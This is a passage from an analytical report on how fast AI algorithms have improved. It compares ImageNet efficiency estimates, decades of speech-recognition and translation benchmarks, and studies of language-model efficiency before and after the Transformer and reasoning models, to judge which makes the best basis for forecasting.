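The choice of networks probably also matters. Hernandez and Brown relied on a few networks retrained with modern code, which can make old designs look better than they were. Erdil and Besiroglu used only results as first published. They also left out networks found by automated search, because these may respond differently to extra compute. This excluded EfficientNet, the last point on the 16-month trend.

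Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that retraining misses improvements in the software libraries that run networks on graphics processors. This explanation is less convincing, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Better libraries could affect the 9-month estimate, though, because Erdil and Besiroglu inferred some networks' compute from training time.

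Using networks at their published size also captures methods that only work well at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a tiny image Transformer the same compute as a 1989 handwriting network and found that it performed poorly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much measured progress in language models may follow the growth of compute rather than the passage of time. If the same is true of vision, the 9-month rate partly reflects how quickly developers were scaling up.

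Finally, the two results don't strictly conflict, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Quoting "the vision rate"

The estimated rate of progress in computer vision depends on the method used, and the choice of method matters more in longer forecasts. *GATE* uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, drawn from studies of vision and language, which matches the estimate of a 9-month doubling time. It gives a probability above 50% to a further gain of four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. That would take a decade at *GATE*'s rate, whereas doubling every 16 months would bring only about a 180-fold gain in the same period.

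Recent forecasting papers reuse these estimates and don't measure progress in vision again. Tadepalli averages four rates of efficiency progress, giving the 9-month figure a weight of one sixth. Replacing it with 16 months would lower the average only from 0.92 to 0.85 log points a year, because the other three rates carry most of the weight. A forecaster who relies on vision alone would have to lower the rate from 0.92 to 0.52.

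The similar rates for vision and language are also weaker evidence than they look. Ho and colleagues adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's method to obtain their 8.4-month estimate for language models, and the two teams overlap. In both models, algorithmic quality depends only on the date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's objection that some laboratories have better methods than others at any given time. He argued that the true growth rate for language models could therefore be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate. The vision study could have a similar flaw, in which case the two rates might agree because both are wrong in the same way.

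Cost figures can mislead a forecaster even more. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms contributed, but so did cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month figure alongside a more than 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

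The 16-month rate suits forecasts of how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known capability falls. The 9-month rate is better suited to forecasting progress at the frontier, but only if the forecast uses its full uncertainty interval.

### How much vision resembles frontier AI

The case for vision is stronger than the case for solvers or chess because researchers improve an image classifier in much the same way as a language model, through training experiments on accelerator chips. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain mainly to five developments:

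- sparser connections within the network
- batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers in a stable range
- residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer
- automated search for better designs
- a better choice of network size

They consider these fairly independent of the task. Some techniques did spread between fields. Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the residual connections in Transformers owe much to work in vision, and ViT-H/14 applied the Transformer to images.

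The main objection is that classifying photographs is a single, narrow task. A classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, and its score can't go above 100%. Other tasks may also improve at different rates. Hernandez and Brown estimated faster progress in translation and games than in vision.

The fixed dataset may matter even more. Hernandez and Brown compared networks trained on the same photographs, so better training data could not contribute to the 44-fold gain. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is uncertain but argues that better data may account for most of the recent software progress in language models. If it does, the 16-month rate omits the largest source of that progress. Image classifiers also have no counterpart to the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

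Data on research effort in image classification are poor. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this probably helped to sustain the pace of progress, but those figures cover all of AI. To estimate returns to research in vision, Ho and Whitfill had to count published papers, a measure that misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Research effort in vision probably also grew at a different rate from effort at frontier laboratories, where staff numbers have more than doubled each year since late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli uses.

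### Verdict on the six tests

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Pass | Classifiers learn from examples, and researchers have to train them to test a change |
| Scope | Fail | One task with fixed categories, although some of the methods work elsewhere |
| Measurement | Pass for the retrained networks, partial for the statistical model | Hernandez and Brown counted operations at fixed accuracy, while Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate most of the compute |
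| Inputs | Fail | Counts of papers are a weak substitute for records of staff and experiments |
| Hardware | Pass | Training compute grew several thousand-fold from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, and both studies separate it from algorithms |
| Selection | Partial | Researchers chose ImageNet because it was famous for rapid progress, but the trend leaves out the breakthrough that made it famous |

Vision is therefore a better source for a rate of progress or a software share than for returns to research. It meets the criteria on both learning and hardware, which no solver or chess engine fully met, and this justifies giving it more weight than those fields. It fails the criterion on scope, which is a reason to keep the forecast range wide, particularly on the fast side, because better data and reinforcement learning could add gains that ImageNet could not measure.

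## Speech recognition and machine translation as long-run evidence

The image classification record starts in 2012, with the breakthrough that made neural networks popular. By then researchers had been running public tests of speech recognition for more than two decades and of machine translation for about one. These records cover years of slow progress before neural networks became the dominant method, and we can now check the forecasts specialists made during those years.

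### Word error rate and BLEU

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. To score it, testers compare its text with a human transcript, called the reference, and count the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

If the reference transcript has 100 words and the recogniser gets 3 wrong, misses 2 and adds 1, the word error rate is 6%. Every word counts equally, so an error on a surname raises the rate as much as an error on "the".

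Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how much of a machine's wording also appears in a human translation:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four. The penalty lowers the score of a translation that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers often multiply them by 100.

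Suppose the human translator wrote "the train to Lyon leaves at noon" and the machine wrote "the Lyon train leaves at noon". All six of the machine's words appear in the human version, but none of its four-word sequences do, so p₄ and the score are both zero. Researchers avoid such results by calculating BLEU over a whole set of texts, but BLEU still favors translations worded like the human one.

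### Speech tests since 1988

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran most of the early speech tests. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* reproduces NIST's chart of the results, which starts in 1988 and covers a succession of tasks. The early tasks used speech read aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. Later ones used spontaneous speech, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. The chart is therefore a set of overlapping curves, none of which covers the whole period.

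Error rates on broadcast news fell quickly at first. The best system had an error rate of 27% in a 1995 pilot using a radio business programme. In *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report a best rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% a year earlier. According to NIST, the broadcast series ended in 1999. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* succeeded it in 2002 and tested both broadcasts and telephone calls.

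Telephone conversation was much harder to recognize. Researchers tested systems on two collections of calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

| Year | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, best system | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| 2016, Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
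| 2016, professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The 1997 and 2016 tests used different calls, so the comparison is approximate. Much of the improvement came after about 2012, when several laboratories began using deep neural networks to match sounds to words.

The 2016 figures come from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). Its claim of human parity rests on margins of 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, so it depends heavily on how careful the human transcribers were. A team at IBM checked this claim by organising its own human transcription. The team concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity was within reach on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

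The reference transcripts contain mistakes too. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected them and departed from the official scoring rules, and found that even commercial recognisers could then achieve word error rates below 5%. At such low rates, Switchboard is no longer very useful for measuring whether recognisers are improving.

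Developers have since moved on to more varied speech. *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, September 2026) describes Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, which was trained on more than 70 languages and is meant for live use with several speakers. Recognition is still far from perfect on difficult recordings, as the translation tests below show.

### Translation from hand-written rules to general models

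The first translation programs used hand-coded dictionaries and grammar rules. Around 1990, researchers at IBM instead used large collections of translated text, such as Canadian parliamentary debates, to estimate which words and phrases tend to correspond. These statistical systems led the field for the next two decades. They were still improving in 2009, when most teams that had entered NIST's Arabic or Chinese test the year before raised their BLEU scores.

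Neural translation replaced statistical machine translation within a few years. Seq2Seq (2014) used one neural network to encode a sentence and another to generate its translation. Google's GNMT followed in 2016 and the Transformer in 2017.

General large language models (LLMs) came next. Researchers have followed their progress at WMT, an annual translation evaluation that began in 2006. The organisers titled their 2023 report "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and a year later they wrote that the LLM era had arrived but translation was "not solved yet".

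In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems on texts chosen to be difficult. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group, whose entries the judges could not reliably tell apart, in only 6 of 15 pairs, compared with 7 of 11 the year before. The languages and texts also changed, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

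Speech transcripts were the hardest material in both years. In 2025 the organisers used Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser, to transcribe clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos. They think recognition errors probably explain the difficulty.

WMT also shows how misleading automatic scores can be. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality score to pick one. BLEU had already fallen out of favour. The 2022 report on WMT's task on scoring methods had "Stop using BLEU" in its title.

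The latest results make human performance look even less like a fixed target. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranks the entries to the 2026 evaluation. Translations that people produced by editing a draft have the best average rank, 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch average 13.3, well behind general models such as GPT 5.5. An automatic scorer may give polished text higher ranks, and the paper leaves that question to the human judges. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy, but that different scoring methods rank the same systems differently.

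### Three forecasts of a plateau

Grace collected several specialists' views in 2013, just as neural networks were starting to transform these fields. Speech researcher Roger Moore had argued in 2012 that progress in transcription was slowing. He thought error rates in conversational speech were approaching a floor somewhere between 20% and 50%. By 2016, Microsoft's system was below that range on both sets of telephone calls. Moore may have meant his range to cover noisier conversations than these, but CallHome was a hard test by the standards of the time.

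Xiong and colleagues credit their result mainly to several neural network designs, used both to match sounds and to predict which words are likely to follow. They also combined the outputs of several recognisers. The floor Moore saw was therefore specific to the older methods, and he could not have learned from their error rates what different methods could do.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a more general pattern in language processing. A trivial method gives a respectable baseline, moderate work brings a noticeable improvement, and a huge effort with large datasets and statistical tuning adds a bit more. After that, returns diminish steadily. Davis mentioned a translation team that had reached a BLEU score of 0.37 when its competitors had 0.35. The difference didn't impress him, but an expert colleague told him that two points were very hard to gain.

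He also described a 1979 program, written by one doctoral student, that extracted facts from news stories with about 40% accuracy. About 35 years later, the best systems reached only around 65%, although he warned that the figures were not comparable.

Davis may well have described statistical translation correctly. He said more tuning was all anyone could do "in the current state of things", and he acknowledged that startling improvements sometimes happen. But he thought that software for most language and vision tasks levels off well below human ability and then improves extremely slowly. Neural translation appeared within two years of his comments, and general models now outrank many human translators at WMT.

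The third forecast, which Moore made in 2003, was that perfect transcription would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training recordings. Two studies of broadcast news had found that each tenfold increase in recordings lowered the error rate by about the same number of percentage points, and Moore extended these trends to zero error.

OpenAI passed the lower figure in 2022 by training the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, but Whisper still makes mistakes. Its training data covered many languages and varied in quality, so this isn't a clean test of Moore's line. The target was unrealistic in any case, since professional transcribers disagreed with the Switchboard reference on almost 6% of the words. More importantly, recognisers came close to human accuracy on Switchboard by changing methods, which an extrapolation based on data alone couldn't anticipate.

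Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, improved sharply at an earlier date and then slowed. In Grace's figures, reported accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but was still only 93.2% in 2008. The tests differed, but the pattern looks much like the one Davis described.

### How much came from methods, data and computation

The most direct evidence on computation comes from Hernandez and Brown, who estimated how much less training compute the Transformer needed to match two earlier systems at English-to-French translation. Seq2Seq used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. A small Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ in its full training run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

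(4.0 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

For GNMT, they used a larger Transformer that caught up 68% of the way through its run:

(1.4 × 10²⁰) ÷ (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

| Comparison | Saving | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT to Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |

Over five years, a 6-month doubling time would multiply efficiency about 1,000-fold, and a 4-month doubling time about 33,000-fold. These forecasts are based on only three translation systems, all from Google, so they have the same single-developer weakness as the Go and Dota estimates. Both comparisons also end with the Transformer, so they aren't independent, and averaging them counts one breakthrough twice.

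The comparisons also leave out the move from statistical to neural translation, just as the ImageNet trend leaves out AlexNet's own breakthrough. Matching Seq2Seq with a statistical system might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

In speech, the evidence on computation is indirect. In the 1998 broadcast test, the best system had an error rate of 13.5%. Among systems that had to process each recording in less than ten times its duration, the best rate was 16.1%, almost the same as the previous year's record without that limit. Extra processing time therefore reduced errors by roughly as much as a year of progress. Microsoft's combination of several recognisers also used extra computation to reduce errors.

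The IBM team notes that almost all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, so systems had little training on the kind of talk in CallHome. Some of the gap between the two error rates therefore reflects the training data, and more recordings like CallHome could have narrowed it without any change in method.

Even the change of method depended partly on hardware. Grace quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who attributed the 2012 ImageNet victory to a well-established kind of neural network, a large dataset and a very efficient program for graphics processors. If he was right, the breakthrough came when computers made an old idea practical, which supports Hanson's suggestion that better hardware drives progress in algorithms.

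### Why an error rate is not a compute saving

Between 1997 and 2016, the best speech recognition error rate on calls between strangers fell about sixfold. The compute-equivalent gain may not be sixfold, because it depends on how quickly extra compute reduces errors, which the test results don't measure.

A sixfold fall in error rates over 19 years could be partly due to better methods and data or entirely due to hardware, depending on how much each doubling of compute cuts errors. Hardware that followed Moore's law would have supplied 9.5 doublings in that time. If each doubling cuts errors by 10%, the fall is equivalent to about 17 doublings, so better methods and data supplied the other 7.5, or one every 30 months. If each doubling cuts errors by 20%, the fall is equivalent to only 8 doublings, so hardware alone would more than account for it, leaving nothing for algorithms.

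A true plateau would make the conversion impossible. If Moore had been right that the older methods could never get below 20%, no amount of compute would have taken them to 5.8%. The compute-equivalent gain from neural networks would then be infinite, and a forecaster couldn't use it to calculate a growth rate.

BLEU scores are harder still to convert into compute, because even an excellent translation rarely matches the reference word for word.

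### What slow years can and cannot predict

The forecasters who predicted plateaus all mistook the limits of the methods of the time for the limits of the task. When a field has progressed slowly for several years, a forecaster can reasonably expect slow progress to continue while its methods stay the same, but should also allow for a change of method.

The long records give a rough estimate of how often such changes occur. Translation has had three since 1990 (statistical systems, neural networks and general language models), while speech recognition has had one clear break since 1988. If changes arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 34% at translation's rate and 12% at speech recognition's. These estimates are based on very few events, and people could disagree about whether general language models count as a separate change.

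The events weren't independent either. Neural networks transformed vision and speech around 2012, translation from 2014 and chess in 2020. A translation forecaster in 2013 therefore had good reason to watch neighbouring fields, just as a chess forecaster later had reason to watch shogi.

### Applying the six tests to speech and translation

| Test | Speech recognition | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
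| Learning | Pass: recognisers learned from recordings long before neural networks | Fail for rule-based systems, pass since |
| Scope | Fail: one task, although testers kept adding harder kinds of speech | Partial: one task, but on texts about almost anything |
| Measurement | Fail: error rates with no conversion to compute | Partial: two estimates of compute saved, both ending with the Transformer |
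| Inputs | Fail: the test results include no record of staff or spending | Fail for the same reason |
| Hardware | Fail: faster computers and better methods both lowered the error rate | Partial: compute figures exist for only a few systems |
| Selection | Pass: NIST designed the tests in advance and kept running them | Pass for NIST and WMT, fail for the compute estimates, which feature famous systems |

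Translation is closer than image classification to what frontier models do, and general models now perform best at it. But its doubling times of 4 and 6 months belong at the fast end of a forecaster's range, because they come from a period of unusual success and would have seemed absurd to a translation researcher in 2012. Speech recognition offers no usable rate. Both records are better evidence than ImageNet of how smooth progress is, since they include the slow years as well as the breakthrough.

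## Language models before 2020 as the analogue

Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it soon became the standard design for language models. Two studies have measured how fast these models improved. One describes a steady trend, and the other attributes most of the gain to a single design change.

### Predicting the next word

A language model reads part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Most models now predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Researchers score it by the probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

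loss (L) = average of −ln(probability given to the correct word)

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives one correct word a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.02, its loss is (0.69 + 3.91) ÷ 2 = 2.30 and its perplexity is 10. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

For decades, most language models worked by counting word sequences. An n-gram model with a three-word window estimates how likely "tea" is after "cup of" by counting how often "cup of tea" appears in a large text. It ignores everything earlier in the sentence, and a longer window soon stops helping because most long sequences never occur twice.

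Recurrent neural networks read one word at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far. The LSTM is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in this summary and what to discard. A Transformer has direct access to any earlier word within a fixed span when it processes each word. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which makes much better use of graphics processors.

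### The 8-month estimate

Ho and colleagues selected their 231 models from a collection of more than 400 because they had a known date, perplexity, quantity of training text and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The perplexities were measured on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and on two versions of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They started from a scaling law for Transformers, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) or more training data (D). Better algorithms enter the equation as if they increased both:

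L = A ÷ (N × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

The terms in brackets are effective parameters and effective data. The number of years since a reference date is t, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so its efficiency grows at the rate a + b:

doubling time in years = ln(2) ÷ (a + b)

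The central estimates of a and b are about 0.06 and 0.90, which gives a doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, the median was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Over five years, the ends of that interval correspond to gains of about 10,000-fold and 18-fold.

The data don't show whether models became more efficient in their use of parameters or of text. In the resamples, a high estimate of one usually came with a low estimate of the other, and only the total was stable. The total also changed fairly little when Ho and colleagues used different versions of the equation. The ten best-fitting versions together gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. A more direct check, comparing the compute of models with similar perplexity, gave 5.9 months at the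 level of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 14.9 at that of Megatron-LM, both from 2019. In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho gives a revised interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or doubling times from 2 to 20 months.

Perplexity can also fall for reasons that have little to do with better learning. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 10%. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30% in one LSTM, so such a switch could look like three years of progress. When Ho and colleagues controlled for vocabulary size, the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.0 months.

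Whitfill's objection, that the true growth rate could be one-ninth of the estimate, is harder to answer. The estimate of b is 0.036, the yearly improvement attributed to algorithms, divided by β, which measures the effect of extra data and which Ho and colleagues put at 0.040. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares this value of β with experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, which imply that β is about nine times as large. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would turn 8.4 months into more than six years. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and selection can also bias the result the other way. If developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the equation counts some of the improvement from their algorithms as an effect of data.

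### How much of this describes the years before 2020

The 8.4-month figure covers 2012 to 2023, so quoting it as the pre-2020 rate is a mistake. Ho and colleagues describe their data from before 2017 as relatively sparse. They analysed 127 models that were not Transformers, most of them recurrent networks. Fitting the equation to these models alone gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include negative values, which would mean algorithms were getting worse. The dataset therefore doesn't give a reliable rate for the period before the Transformer.

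Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 split, the year the Transformer appeared. They don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they note that their method could miss smaller changes.

Algorithms' share of the credit fell over the same years. Using Shapley values, the method that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to vision, Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of models:

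| Comparison | Algorithms | More parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 21% | 79% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 95% |

They think the share fell mainly because spending on compute accelerated. The Transformer is credited with only 21%, which is still odd given how completely it replaced earlier designs.

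Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, alongside a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute. Algorithmic progress then accounts for 42% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. But Ho and colleagues observed no saving as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they doubt that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

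### Rebuilding the gain one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions could have produced a 22,000-fold gain. In experiments called ablations, they took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
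|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps signals in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |

The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. An old part may fit badly in an otherwise modern network, so that removing the modern part reduces performance by more than its invention improved it. Forecasters who multiply the gains reported in separate papers will overestimate the total gain in the same way.

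Three other improvements were hard to test at this size: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for all three raises the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent gains. To estimate these, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for each design, using models of up to 29 million parameters:

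loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They found α to be 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 19% in a Transformer and 14% in an LSTM. To match the Transformer's improvement from a tenfold increase in compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times as much compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. An early Transformer had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that the refinements they tested help about equally at every scale.

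Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The second row shows the gain from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of their additional compute into larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow together. The 3.7-fold gain applies only if developers had been following the earlier advice, and Gundlach and colleagues say this is unclear for many models.

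Efficiency rose 3,360-fold in total from 2012 to 2023, doubling every 11 months. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, it rose about 20-fold over the same period, doubling every two and a half years. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. On a logarithmic scale it is 86% as large, which falls within Grace's old rule of 50 to 100%. Language models at small scale therefore improved about as fast as the rule predicts, and the exceptional rates appear only with large amounts of compute.

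Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the compute budgets the study applies them to. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The total is therefore very uncertain, but their conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of it held in all these variations.

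### A smooth trend or a rare jump

Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of their 22,000-fold total, compared with 72% in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

The difference probably comes from the equations. Ho and colleagues assume that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grew with compute, and compute grew every year, the growing advantage would appear in their estimates as a stream of new inventions. They also tried versions in which the response to scale could change, and these fitted the data almost as well. We can't tell from the historical record whether progress was a steady 8-month trend or one large step that became more valuable as training runs grew.

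For a forecaster, the distinction matters because everyone already uses Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant two times that of an ordinary Transformer, a growth rate of zero. A forecast that starts from today's models needs the comparison with an ordinary Transformer, whereas the 8-month trend may consist largely of gains measured against an older architecture.

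Expected growth in compute also matters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two rates of efficiency improvement from an extrapolation of the same experiments to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute still came from the move to the Transformer.

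Forethought draws no simple conclusion about how fast algorithms will improve. Larger training runs may make it worthwhile to use methods that nobody could have recognised as useful before, much as Hanson suggested that programmers adopt methods with high overheads once computers are fast enough. Past rates would then be a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next scale, and progress could be faster or slower than before.

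### Gains that the experiments may have missed

Defenders of a smoother trend can reply that ablations only cover what researchers think to test. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their total is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, and that better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations could account for the difference. They ran no experiments on data.

Data may be the most important omission. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most measured algorithmic progress comes from better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer data produced a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year,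 well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would suggest.

These results partly support the reply. Data improved through a series of small steps that the LSTM experiments could not detect, so a forecaster should not expect near-stagnation between jumps. But 1.57-fold a year means doubling every 18 months, still far slower than every 8 months. Patel and Han list several gains that their experiment would miss, including methods that help only at larger scale or with longer texts. They also think that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, in which case the 12-fold gain would be smaller at the frontier.

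Mixture-of-experts designs could account for more of the gap. Forethought cites two studies that estimated their advantage at 7-fold and 20-fold in large training runs, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2-fold. But in both studies the advantage grows with compute, so these designs add another scale-dependent step rather than many small, steady gains.

The competing readings lead to very different five-year forecasts:

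| Reading of the record | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend | 8.4 months | 140× |
| Public designs and data improve as in 2019–2025 | 18 months | 9.5× |
| Only refinements and mixture-of-experts, at the 2017–2023 rate | 52 months | 2.2× |
| The same refinements, plus one step like the Transformer | Not a steady rate | About 170× |

The last row uses the 77-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Transformer at 2017 levels of compute. One such jump in eleven years implies about a 37% chance of another in any five-year period, though a single event is very weak evidence for that frequency. Still, a forecaster who expects rare jumps should set the median far below 140-fold and keep a substantial probability of exceeding it.

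### How early language models do on the six tests

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Pass | The models learn from text, and frontier developers still use the same kind of training |
| Scope | Partial | Predicting text draws on almost any subject, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a task |
| Measurement | Partial | A scaling law converts perplexity into compute, but the result depends on the equation, and the controlled experiments are tiny |
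| Inputs | Fail | The dataset describes models and contains no record of research staff or spending |
| Hardware | Partial | Compute grew about a million-fold, enough for scale-dependent gains to appear, but it grew alongside the algorithms and is hard to separate from them |
| Selection | Partial | Ho and colleagues gathered models widely and didn't pick famous successes, but bigger models may have come from developers with better methods |

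Of the candidate fields, language models before 2020 best match frontier models on learning and scope together, and no other candidate covers more of what frontier developers do. The 8.4-month rate is a reasonable starting point for the first stage of training if compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it did when the Transformer's advantage was widening. If compute growth slows, the 13-month rate is a better starting point, but even that is too fast unless researchers find another change as large as the Transformer.

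## Testing for a break between older language models and reasoning models

The 8.4-month doubling time covers only pre-training, the first stage of training. A forecaster who applies it to reasoning models assumes that the rate held after developers changed how they build and use their models. A structural break is a date after which a trend follows a different rule. If there was one, the average rate over both periods does not describe either period.

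### What changed, and when

Researchers used to score language models by perplexity but now score them on tasks, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. An improvement can affect the two measures differently. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that better training data has raised benchmark scores but has probably improved perplexity less. Gains on one measure also can't be converted into gains on the other, because an LSTM from 2016 would score at chance on GPQA.

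The source of the gains also changed. They used to come mostly from architecture and pre-training, but developers have since put great effort into better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, estimates that early reasoning models improved efficiency roughly 10-fold on GPQA and a mathematics benchmark.

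Meanwhile, reinforcement learning took up a larger share of training compute. Epoch AI estimates in its notes on training compute that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pre-training. A slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that July implied that its reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training. Estimates of training efficiency leave out the inference compute used to produce longer answers.

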